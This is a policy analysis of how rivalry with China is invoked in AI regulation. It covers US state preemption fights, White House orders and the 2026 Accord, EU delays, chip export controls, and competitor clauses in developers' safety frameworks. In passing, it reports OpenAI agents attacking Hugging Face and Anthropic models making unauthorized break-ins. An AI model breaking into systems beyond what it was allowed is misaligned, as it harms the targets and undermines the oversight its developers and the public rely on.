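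In February 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Doug Fiefia's bill, HB 286, and considered it "unfixable". Besides its safety rules, the bill would have required child protection plans for popular chatbots. It had passed a House committee unanimously but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Utah's Republican senators had reason to listen to a Republican White House whether or not they were worried about China. In June, Fiefia won a Republican primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote, so his quarrel with the White House does not seem to have lost him much support.

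Connecticut's Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, by contrast, signed a broad AI law, SB 5, after CCIA had asked him to veto it, saying it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment". China's progress was the same for all three states, so it can't explain why Connecticut passed its law and Utah did not. The governors' and legislators' parties and the threat of lawsuits explain more of the difference.

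### What Congress would get in return for preemption

Since the moratorium failed, supporters of preemption have offered more in exchange for it.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | States could not enforce most AI laws for ten years | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| March 2026 | White House legislative framework | A "minimally burdensome national standard" would replace state rules | It has no legal force unless Congress acts |
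| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a draft | States could not regulate the development of models for three years | Its two lead sponsors introduced a new bill in July |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | States could not impose new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | One of the sponsors is rewriting it |
| November 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act, in outline | Stricter state laws would survive and weaker ones would give way | The other sponsor had not agreed by December 1 |

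The moratorium would have suspended state laws without setting federal safety standards for developers in their place. The June 2026 draft, by Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would have set some federal standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that it would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers that broke the rules could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day.

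The draft would have turned frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois into federal standards, which state attorneys general could have helped to enforce. In return, developers would have been exempt for three years from state laws on how they build models, though states could still have regulated how people use those models. In their statements, the sponsors defended this bargain by appealing to American leadership, but they did not name China. Obernolte said the draft would ensure the United States "continues to lead the world in AI", and Trahan said it would meet the technology's challenges "without smothering American innovation".

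Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety rules, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from responding to new harms. His group advertised in Trahan's home state against a ban on state AI laws. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. Fiefia, one of the signers, told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith. Their complaint was mainly about who should make the rules and how quickly legislators could change them.

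The July bill left states free to protect minors, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and set conditions on their own purchases. These exceptions would have addressed some of the child-safety concerns that had helped defeat the moratorium, but the bill would still have prevented states from adding to the federal rules on frontier developers.

CCIA's case for preemption is mainly about cost. Its chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would come from extra tax revenue due to faster AI adoption, so nearly all of the estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and what that costs the economy.

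Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, gave the December panel a more concrete example, saying that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do so. He also warned that small companies might withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult. A company with no foreign competitors could have these problems too, and a strict federal law could solve them just as well as a lenient one. Butler argued for a federal law that matched the strongest state protections.

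### Advertisements and super PACs

The industry has spent some of its political money on warnings about China. In 2025 the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran Facebook and television advertisements about an AI race with China and the need to "protect America's competitive edge". Its head argued that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". In *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, Capelouto (2026) describes a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to make videos portraying China as a technological threat.

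Developers and investors have also funded super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million. It supports candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta launched two super PACs of its own, one to shape AI policy in California and the other to support candidates for state office who agree with its policies.

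A legislator who votes against a safety rule after such a campaign may believe the warning about China. She may also fear that a group with $100 million will spend it against her at the next election, whatever the subject of its advertisements. Both motives produce the same vote, so records of votes and donations cannot show how much the warning contributed. Developers have also funded the other side. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

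### After the midterm elections

The elections changed who controls the legislation, though the exit polls do not show whether voters rejected the warning about China. On November 19, 2026, sixteen days after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan published the outline that would let stricter state laws stay in force, an approach known as floor preemption because the federal law sets a minimum. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico, her new version would also expand incident reporting. Developers would have to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

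Obernolte had not signed on by the start of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She could hardly have done so in a Republican House, so the election probably made the stronger version possible. But she has been under pressure to protect state laws since at least June, and she may always have wanted more than Obernolte would accept.

Democrats still cannot make law by themselves. They will have at least 259 seats in the House, where 218 votes are enough to pass a bill, but only 56 in the Senate, where ending debate normally takes 60 votes. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats can block a preemption bill much more easily than they can pass a bill of their own, and state laws will remain in force in the meantime unless a court strikes them down.

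The states may also be harder for the Trump administration to intimidate. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, six more than before, and they won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Attorneys general defend state laws when the Justice Department sues, and the new ones may be less willing than their predecessors to back down.

Competition with other countries will remain a theme in the new Congress. In November, House Democrats and Republicans formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which aims to reduce AI's dangers without sacrificing American leadership. Its members evidently think the country can have safety rules and stay ahead, which was also Cantwell's position when she opposed the moratorium.

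OpenAI had changed its position before the election. In March 2025 it wanted companies to work with the government on a "purely voluntary" basis, but on September 9, 2026, it called for mandatory national AI safety rules, Reuters reported. A likely reason is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents that July, which had made voluntary oversight harder to defend. The change can't have come from a belief that China was out of contention, because Chinese models were still only months behind. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to prefer a national law, since Congress could use it to override stricter state laws. Its demand for mandatory rules is therefore compatible with its 2025 request for preemption.

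### Who spread the story of a race

*When the Chips Are Down*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, examines who promoted the story of an AI race with China between 2017 and 2025 and what they wanted. The evidence Liu presents in Transformer consists of congressional testimony, submissions to the government, advertisements, essays and press reports of private briefings. The researchers put these in order and compare what each speaker said about China with the contracts, subsidies or rules at stake.

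They find that technology and defense companies began citing rivalry with China soon after it published its AI plan in 2017. Companies facing regulation did so to argue for lighter rules, and military suppliers did so to argue for a larger budget. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million defense contract in 2022, and Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

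Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in his own paper, which Rendall and colleagues quote as concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) likewise describes the real race to general AI as one among mostly American companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba have similar goals, though the Chinese government may not share them.

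*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of transcripts from Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, also supports part of this account. Industry witnesses often appealed to hostility between countries and associated lightly regulated AI with American values, and several senators then did the same. The order suggests that the witnesses influenced the senators, but the senators may have held these views before the hearings.

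Some witnesses used China as an example of bad regulation. Rijul Gupta, the head of DeepMedia AI, warned senators against adopting rules like China's. Zuckerberg, by contrast, suggested that China would benefit from having looser rules than the United States. Both arguments can hold only if China regulates AI too heavily in some areas and too lightly in others.

The study by Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues identifies people who invoked China, but it can't show how often this worked. To measure the effect, the researchers would also need comparable lobbying campaigns that did not invoke China, because contracts and looser rules that came after a warning might have come without it. Hashim is also the editor of Transformer, so its account is not independent confirmation of the study.

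US officials have used the fear that China would reach general AI first to justify opposite policies. Under Biden, advisers who held this fear cited it as a reason to restrict chip exports. Under Trump, officials cited it as a reason to remove safety rules and sell American technology more widely. Each administration's other beliefs about AI and regulation largely determined which policies it chose.

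## Governments that point at a rival, to loosen rules and to tighten them

An American president can often act on a warning about China without waiting for Congress. Since January 2025, Donald Trump has used this power mostly to loosen rules. He has cancelled his predecessor's order on AI, refused to sign a new one, and decided which chips Nvidia may sell to Chinese companies. American officials have also cited China to impose restrictions, and other governments cite their own rivals.

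### The repeal of Biden's order and the AI Action Plan

In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers to give the government the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. The order relied heavily on voluntary commitments and created no formal licensing system, according to Gulf News' *Trump postpones AI order signing, 'I didn't like what I was seeing'*. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This did not automatically undo what agencies had done under the order, so three days later he signed the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directed officials to review every action taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of America's "global AI dominance".

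The second order does not name China or any other rival. The White House (2025) complained in a fact sheet that Biden had imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control". David Sacks then cited China to defend the repeal of Biden's order, arguing that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had proved Trump right. But R1 can't have been the reason for the repeal, because Trump had promised it during his campaign and DeepSeek released R1 on the day it happened, according to Transformer.

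Every model at the frontier during the almost 15 months that Biden's order was in force was American, according to Epoch AI's data. The order may still have burdened developers, but handing over test results is unlikely to delay a model for long.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) extended the deregulation to the rest of the government. It told the president's budget office to work with all agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to have agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding. It also called for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations and settlements, to remove any that unduly burdened AI innovation. At the plan's launch that July, Trump called the competition with China "a fight that will define the 21st century", DIGIT reported.

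The plan contains some evidence against its own case for deregulation. It says the main obstacle to benefiting from AI is often slow adoption by large organizations, not a shortage of models. The causes it lists include distrust of the technology, complex regulation, and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". If that is right, a clear safety standard could help the United States adopt AI faster.

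The plan also tightens export rules. It has chapters on enforcing chip export controls and closing gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. According to PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*, the plan offers allies complete packages of American AI technology while expanding the controls that keep such technology from adversaries.

### The order that Trump postponed

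In the spring of 2026, Anthropic developed Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company limited who could use it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted safeguards against such models, and officials spent weeks drafting an executive order. The White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign it on May 21. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026).

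The draft order required nothing of developers. CBS News' *Trump says he's postponing AI executive order* cites a source who said the draft covered the security of Pentagon and civilian government systems, the use of AI tools, and a voluntary framework for new models. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe the framework from a leaked copy. A developer could ask the government whether its model was a "covered frontier model", one whose hacking abilities exceeded a threshold set by the National Security Agency in classified tests. It could then let the government examine the model before release, so that officials and selected companies could repair the flaws it found. The draft stated that nothing in the framework's section authorized a mandatory license.

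Trump said he had postponed the order because "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and he did not want to get in the way of that lead. He added that the order "could have been a blocker". CBS News noted that it was unclear which provisions he objected to.

Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg all called Trump to object. Sacks no longer worked for the White House, and earlier that week he had reportedly indicated he would not oppose the framework. He told Trump that voluntary review would become licensing in practice and slow releases, and that a later president could make it compulsory. Frazier and Rozenshtein add that he warned of handing China the lead. However, one of their sources said that Trump "just hates regulation", in which case he may have needed little persuading.

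Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the framework, although their models were the most likely to need review. They may have thought the delay was tolerable, or expected a testing system to suit companies that already tested a lot.

The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. A company that granted the full period for every model would release each one about 13 weeks late. If its engineers kept working on the next model in the meantime, a 30-week American lead in released models would fall to 17 weeks and stay there. But participation was voluntary, and a company could do some of its own testing during the same 90 days.

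Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a company that takes part releases its models later than one that does not. They also cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, perhaps more than the government's testers could handle. They still think the security benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

Twelve days after the postponement, Trump signed an order nearly identical to the draft. The main change, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), was to cut the government's access from 90 days to 30. In the example above, the lead would fall to about 26 weeks instead of 17. Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days of access, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed text, *Promoting Advanced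 Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), mentions theft by "adversaries" but does not name China. The warning about China may have helped opponents of the draft win the 60-day reduction, though they did not persuade Trump to abandon the framework.

### Control without a published rule

The administration restricted some models anyway. It had already stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, Kahn reports. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to take two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

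Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*, describes these actions and a protest letter from five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand of New York. The senators argued that if the government could withdraw American models with little notice, customers would switch to foreign models, including Chinese ones. They asked which standards officials used to judge a model dangerous, what legal authority the officials had, and how a company could appeal. By then the administration had finished but not published its voluntary framework.

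Unlike Trump, who had cited China as a reason to avoid rules, the senators cited it as a reason to write them down. The senators' prediction is open to doubt. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that companies choose Chinese models mainly because they cost less and are easier to adapt, though he agreed that the administration's unpredictability made the problem worse.

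### What the White House Accord asks of companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on frontier developers to slow down so that safety work could catch up. House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. Trump also rejected a slowdown. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes this to Trump's view of AI as a contest with China. According to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), Trump also rejected calls for joint safety work with Beijing, despite agreeing to talks.

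On September 29 Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, adding that "we're leading by a lot", as Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports. The same day he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four steps that each company agreed to take:

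1. Monitor its models during training and use, particularly for dangers involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, and make sure that they do not break into computer systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them too.
4. Appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

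The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would oversee it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. But it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes. California's frontier law, SB 53, is a useful comparison:

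| | White House Accord | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | The six companies that signed | Every large frontier developer the law covers |
| Outside audits | Yes | No |
| Who receives information | A committee of the company's board | The public gets safety plans, and the state gets reports of serious incidents |
| Penalty for breaking it | None | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

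The accord is stricter than SB 53 on outside audits, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it has no government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Microsoft and Amazon were also free to stay out. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign. A signatory that skipped its audit might face a lawsuit for misleading customers, but it would not have broken a safety law.

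The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. A law could require the same precautions, add penalties, and cover every developer. Companies that already follow the accord would lose little extra time by complying, so competition with China would be a weak reason for them to oppose such a law.

Trump's claim to be "leading by a lot" also fits poorly with his opposition to guardrails, since a larger lead leaves more room for precautions. Sacks's claim that China is only three to six months behind would be a better reason to worry about delay. Trump could reply, roughly as he did in his June order, that the lead is large because the United States has so few rules, but American companies also led while Biden's reporting rule was in force.

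### The European Union's delay

The European Union has also loosened its AI rules, and officials cited competition as part of the reason. Under the original AI Act, most duties on "high-risk" systems would have applied from August 2026, and duties on AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, proposed delaying both, and the EU has since moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

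The Commission's specific reason was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would use to show compliance, and some member states had not yet chosen authorities to enforce the rules. Companies would have had to meet legal duties before they had detailed guidance on how to do so.

The Commission put the delay in a "digital omnibus", a package of changes officially meant to reduce paperwork and make European companies more competitive. The package draws on a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, who warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in advanced technology. In September 2025 Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood.

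In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had already asked the EU for a two-year pause, partly because of global competition. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one. The United States was a competitor, and the Trump administration was also pressing the EU to relax its digital rules and threatening tariffs.

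Two details suggest that the missing standards were more than a pretext. The Commission first proposed that the duties start once the standards and other support were ready, and by the later dates at the latest. The delay also did not affect the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. If the Commission had mainly wanted to help Mistral catch up with OpenAI and DeepSeek, those duties would have been the more obvious ones to postpone. The desire to compete probably made officials more willing to grant a delay that had a separate justification.

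### Beijing's use of the American rival

Chinese officials and state media name the United States as the rival, mainly to resist American restrictions rather than to argue for looser rules in China. After Amodei called for a slowdown, the *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, argued that both the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused were trying to contain China. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quotes the telecommunications analyst Ma Jihua, who said American firms were nervous about Chinese progress and "all want others to slow down while they keep running."

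Amodei had given the newspaper some support for this reading. In the same essay, he urged tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against Chinese companies that train their models on the output of American models. According to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, he also wanted democratic countries to slow down only as much as they could without losing the American lead. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Amodei's plan required China to stay behind.

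But a slowdown would begin with American companies, which would be an odd way to hold China back. Ma's prediction that no company would really slow down also looked weaker two weeks later, when OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, though a company can halt one release without slowing its research. If both a slowdown and a refusal to slow down count as evidence of containment, it is hard to see what US policy toward American developers could count against the theory.

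The accusation that American safety proposals are attempts at containment helps China in negotiations, because it lets China reject limits on its own developers while demanding chips. Chen quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, who said that AI governance should not become a tool for preserving existing technological advantages. That argument may appeal to countries that fear losing access to American technology. At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July 2026, China's ambassador presented China as helping other countries share in the benefits of AI.

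Both articles rely on experts chosen by a party newspaper, so they are good evidence of the message Beijing wants to send but not of what Chinese officials say in private. Still, Chen treats the risks of AI as real rather than as an American invention. The article describes unauthorized break-ins by Anthropic's models and argues that the winner of a race could not escape such dangers.

### Chip controls and the dispute over dependence

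American officials who want to slow China's progress in AI have mainly restricted its access to chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialized chips, and Nvidia designs most of them. In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licenses to export the most advanced ones, and equipment for making them, to China. The month before, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

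The policy had support from researchers and executives who expected general AI soon. Transformer describes Amodei's 2024 proposal for an "entente", in which a group of democracies would develop AI quickly while denying their rivals the necessary chips. The group would offer other countries a share of the benefits for joining. Amodei warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first.

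His support for chip controls fits his support for safety rules at home. If the controls enlarge the American lead, developers can spend more time on safety before a Chinese company catches up. He told CBS that China's refusal to slow down would be the "toughest dilemma" for his plan, Qi reports. But the controls might make China less careful, as the model by Stafford and colleagues suggests for a hostile rival that is slightly behind.

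Amodei also has a commercial interest in the controls. Bresnick says the high prices that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge are a large part of the appeal of Chinese models, so anything that weakens Chinese developers helps Anthropic keep its customers.

Nvidia has an even more direct interest in selling chips. It has called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". The argument for selling is that Chinese developers who buy Nvidia's chips would write their software to run on them, which would make it hard to switch. Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei would then have fewer customers and less money to improve their own products. If the United States refused to sell, those chipmakers would get the whole Chinese market.

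Even if Chinese companies come to depend on Nvidia's chips, as the company hopes, the chips would help them train better models immediately, while the United States would gain leverage only if it was willing to cut off supplies later. Chinese officials can also see the danger of dependence. In 2025 they discouraged companies from buying the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for China under the export limits. That suggests Beijing wants a domestic chip industry whether or not American companies sell to China.

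Trump largely accepted the case for sales in December 2025, when he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which are more powerful than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that, according to licensing records, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026. They included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals therefore provide almost no evidence about whether sales make China dependent.

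### The year-end defense bill

In November 2026, supporters of chip controls gained an unexpected advantage when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after news reports that Chinese intelligence might have targeted him. The board reinstated him 11 days later under pressure from Trump and Vice President JD Vance. Members of both parties then tried to add chip restrictions to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes and which can include measures that might otherwise never get a vote.

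One of the proposals, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. It would also stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely. A Chinese developer can train a model without owning chips by renting computing time from a data center in another country. The Commerce Department had issued an interim rule against this practice on November 16, but a law would be harder for a president to reverse. It would also prevent the president from approving more sales of the chips it covered.

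Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions to the bill. On December 1 lawmakers were still circulating different versions of the text, so it was unclear which restrictions the final bill would include.

The suspicions about Huang made the controls more popular but added no information about how much the chips help Chinese developers. Lau and colleagues describe a *New York Times* investigation that provided better evidence. It found that the Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200 chips or assemble servers with them, and that some had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. Even someone who thinks sales to ordinary Chinese companies are harmless therefore has a reason to doubt the government's screening of customers.

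### G42's break with its Chinese suppliers

The United States has also used its rivalry with China to influence companies in other countries. One was G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser. G42 used Huawei equipment and had invested in Chinese technology companies. American officials feared that advanced American technology might reach China through G42, and in January 2024 the chairman of a House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on the company.

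By then G42 had begun to shift from China toward the United States. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in December 2023 that the company could not work with both the Americans and the Chinese, and that it was phasing out Chinese hardware. In February 2024 its investment fund said it had sold its Chinese holdings. Two months later, Microsoft announced a large investment in G42, backed by a security agreement that both companies had worked out with their governments.

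| Party | What it gave | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | Removal of Chinese equipment, sale of its Chinese investments, and acceptance of security conditions on American technology | $1.5 billion, Microsoft's cloud services, and a better chance of buying restricted chips |
| Microsoft | The $1.5 billion and access to its technology | A minority stake, a seat on G42's board, and G42's business |
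| US government | Support for the deal and, later, export licenses | Less Chinese technology in an important Emirati company, and more control over how American technology is used there |

The Trump administration continued the exchange that its predecessor had arranged. In November 2025 it authorized exports to G42 of up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

American officials controlled whether G42 could get the chips it needed, so they did not have to persuade it that China was dangerous. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said that a country could not be in both China's camp and America's on emerging technology. G42 could test that warning more easily than a senator can test a prediction about Chinese progress, because the United States could refuse to license the chips. The same method would work less well on a company that could get equally good chips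 from China.

The agreement restricted which suppliers G42 could use and how American technology could be used, which is different from making its models safe. The governments have not published the full terms, so outsiders can't check how well G42 has complied. But the case shows that a government can invoke a rival to obtain new restrictions as well as remove old ones, if it has something to offer in return.

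### Why the same rival supports opposite policies

A country's lead depends on its own speed and its rival's. Someone who fears China can try to protect the American lead by removing rules at home, by making it harder for Chinese companies to develop AI, or both. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about almost every policy:

| Speaker | Rules for American developers | Chip sales to China |
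|---|---|---|
| Trump | Mostly voluntary | Allow approved sales |
| Johnson | No moratorium, with companies regulating themselves | Restrict |
| Amodei | Stricter | Restrict |

Someone could also favor stricter rules at home and freer chip sales to China, perhaps to reassure China that the United States was not seeking dominance. Few people who warn about a Chinese victory take that position, because it risks slowing American developers while helping Chinese ones catch up.

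Restrictions on China can offset the delay a safety rule causes. In the earlier example with the longest delay, safety testing set American developers back 12 weeks a year. If chip controls slowed Chinese developers by about 23%, they would lose 12 weeks too, and the American lead would stay the same. For a rule that caused a delay of only three weeks a year, a 6% slowdown would be enough. Ahmed forecasts that the gap could grow from six or seven months to as many as nine. If that proves correct, the increase would offset roughly one year of the 12-week delay.

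Johnson's support for chip restrictions should therefore make him less worried that safety rules will slow American developers. He could answer that the United States needs both chip restrictions and looser rules, because its lead should be as large as possible. On that view, any safety rule that delays developers by even a day is a mistake, however large the lead. Amodei, by contrast, wants a lead so that developers can use some of it to be careful. Before accepting a warning about China, a legislator could ask the speaker how many months of lead would be enough, and how he would use any time beyond that.

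## Company safety policies that depend on what competitors do

A developer that writes its own safety rules can also decide when competition excuses it from them. Several frontier developers have included clauses about competitors in their published policies on catastrophic risk. These clauses matter most when a model approaches a dangerous ability, because that is when the policy would otherwise require the company to wait.

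### What the clauses require

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" ability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" ability also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

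The competitor clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements in a field if another frontier developer builds or releases a High or Critical system in that field without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the other developer did, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

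OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose as one factor when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The duty to make a public acknowledgement does not cover this judgment. OpenAI could therefore count a competitor's carelessness in a model's favor without formally using the clause, provided it still concluded that its safeguards were sufficient.

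Anthropic starts from the opposite position. In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to delay its models in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
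- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Safeguards are mandatory | Delay is optional |
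| What changes this | A competitor lacks comparable safeguards | Anthropic is clearly ahead, or all relevant competitors are careful |
| Who decides | Company leaders, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a board committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if comparisons with competitors play a major role |
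| What competition can relax | Safeguards in the affected field | The stricter standard that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry |
| What the company must publish | The change, and evidence that it is still more careful than the competitor | How its models and precautions compare with competitors', how this affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation |
| What stays fixed | More protection than the careless competitor provides | Existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, and a risk report every three to six months |

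The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Its approval is an extra check on the argument that a risky model is acceptable because competitors' models are risky too.

The different starting points matter when evidence about competitors is poor, as it usually is. OpenAI's requirements stay in place if it cannot confirm that a competitor was careless, whereas Anthropic's promise to match its competitors does not apply if it cannot confirm that all of them are careful. Suppose each of four relevant competitors independently has an 80% chance of providing strong evidence of its precautions. The chance that all four do so is only 41%, and a single company that does not could leave Anthropic free to continue.

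Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI left themselves flexibility less explicitly in their 2025 policies. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presented some precautions as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Internal councils oversee the framework, but the company did not specify how careless others would have to be before it could decline to adopt those precautions.

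In its framework from the same month, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a competitor had already released a model that made the attack possible, Meta's own model might not meet that description, and the promise would not apply. Meta would have no change to announce, because it would not have relaxed any rule.

In August 2025 xAI set a fixed target of answering fewer than 1 in 20 prohibited questions in tests. But it allowed itself to release a risky model if it expected the benefits to outweigh the harm, for example because the model would help defenders more than attackers. This exception is broad enough to make a competitor clause largely unnecessary.

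These clauses may also be hard for a regulator to enforce. California's frontier law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but OpenAI and Anthropic address such laws in documents separate from their voluntary safety policies. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, covers specific regulatory obligations, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. A company that broke a promise made only in its voluntary policy might not have broken the California law.

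### How Anthropic's pledge to pause changed

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability.

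The old pledge already had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. From 2024, a footnote allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

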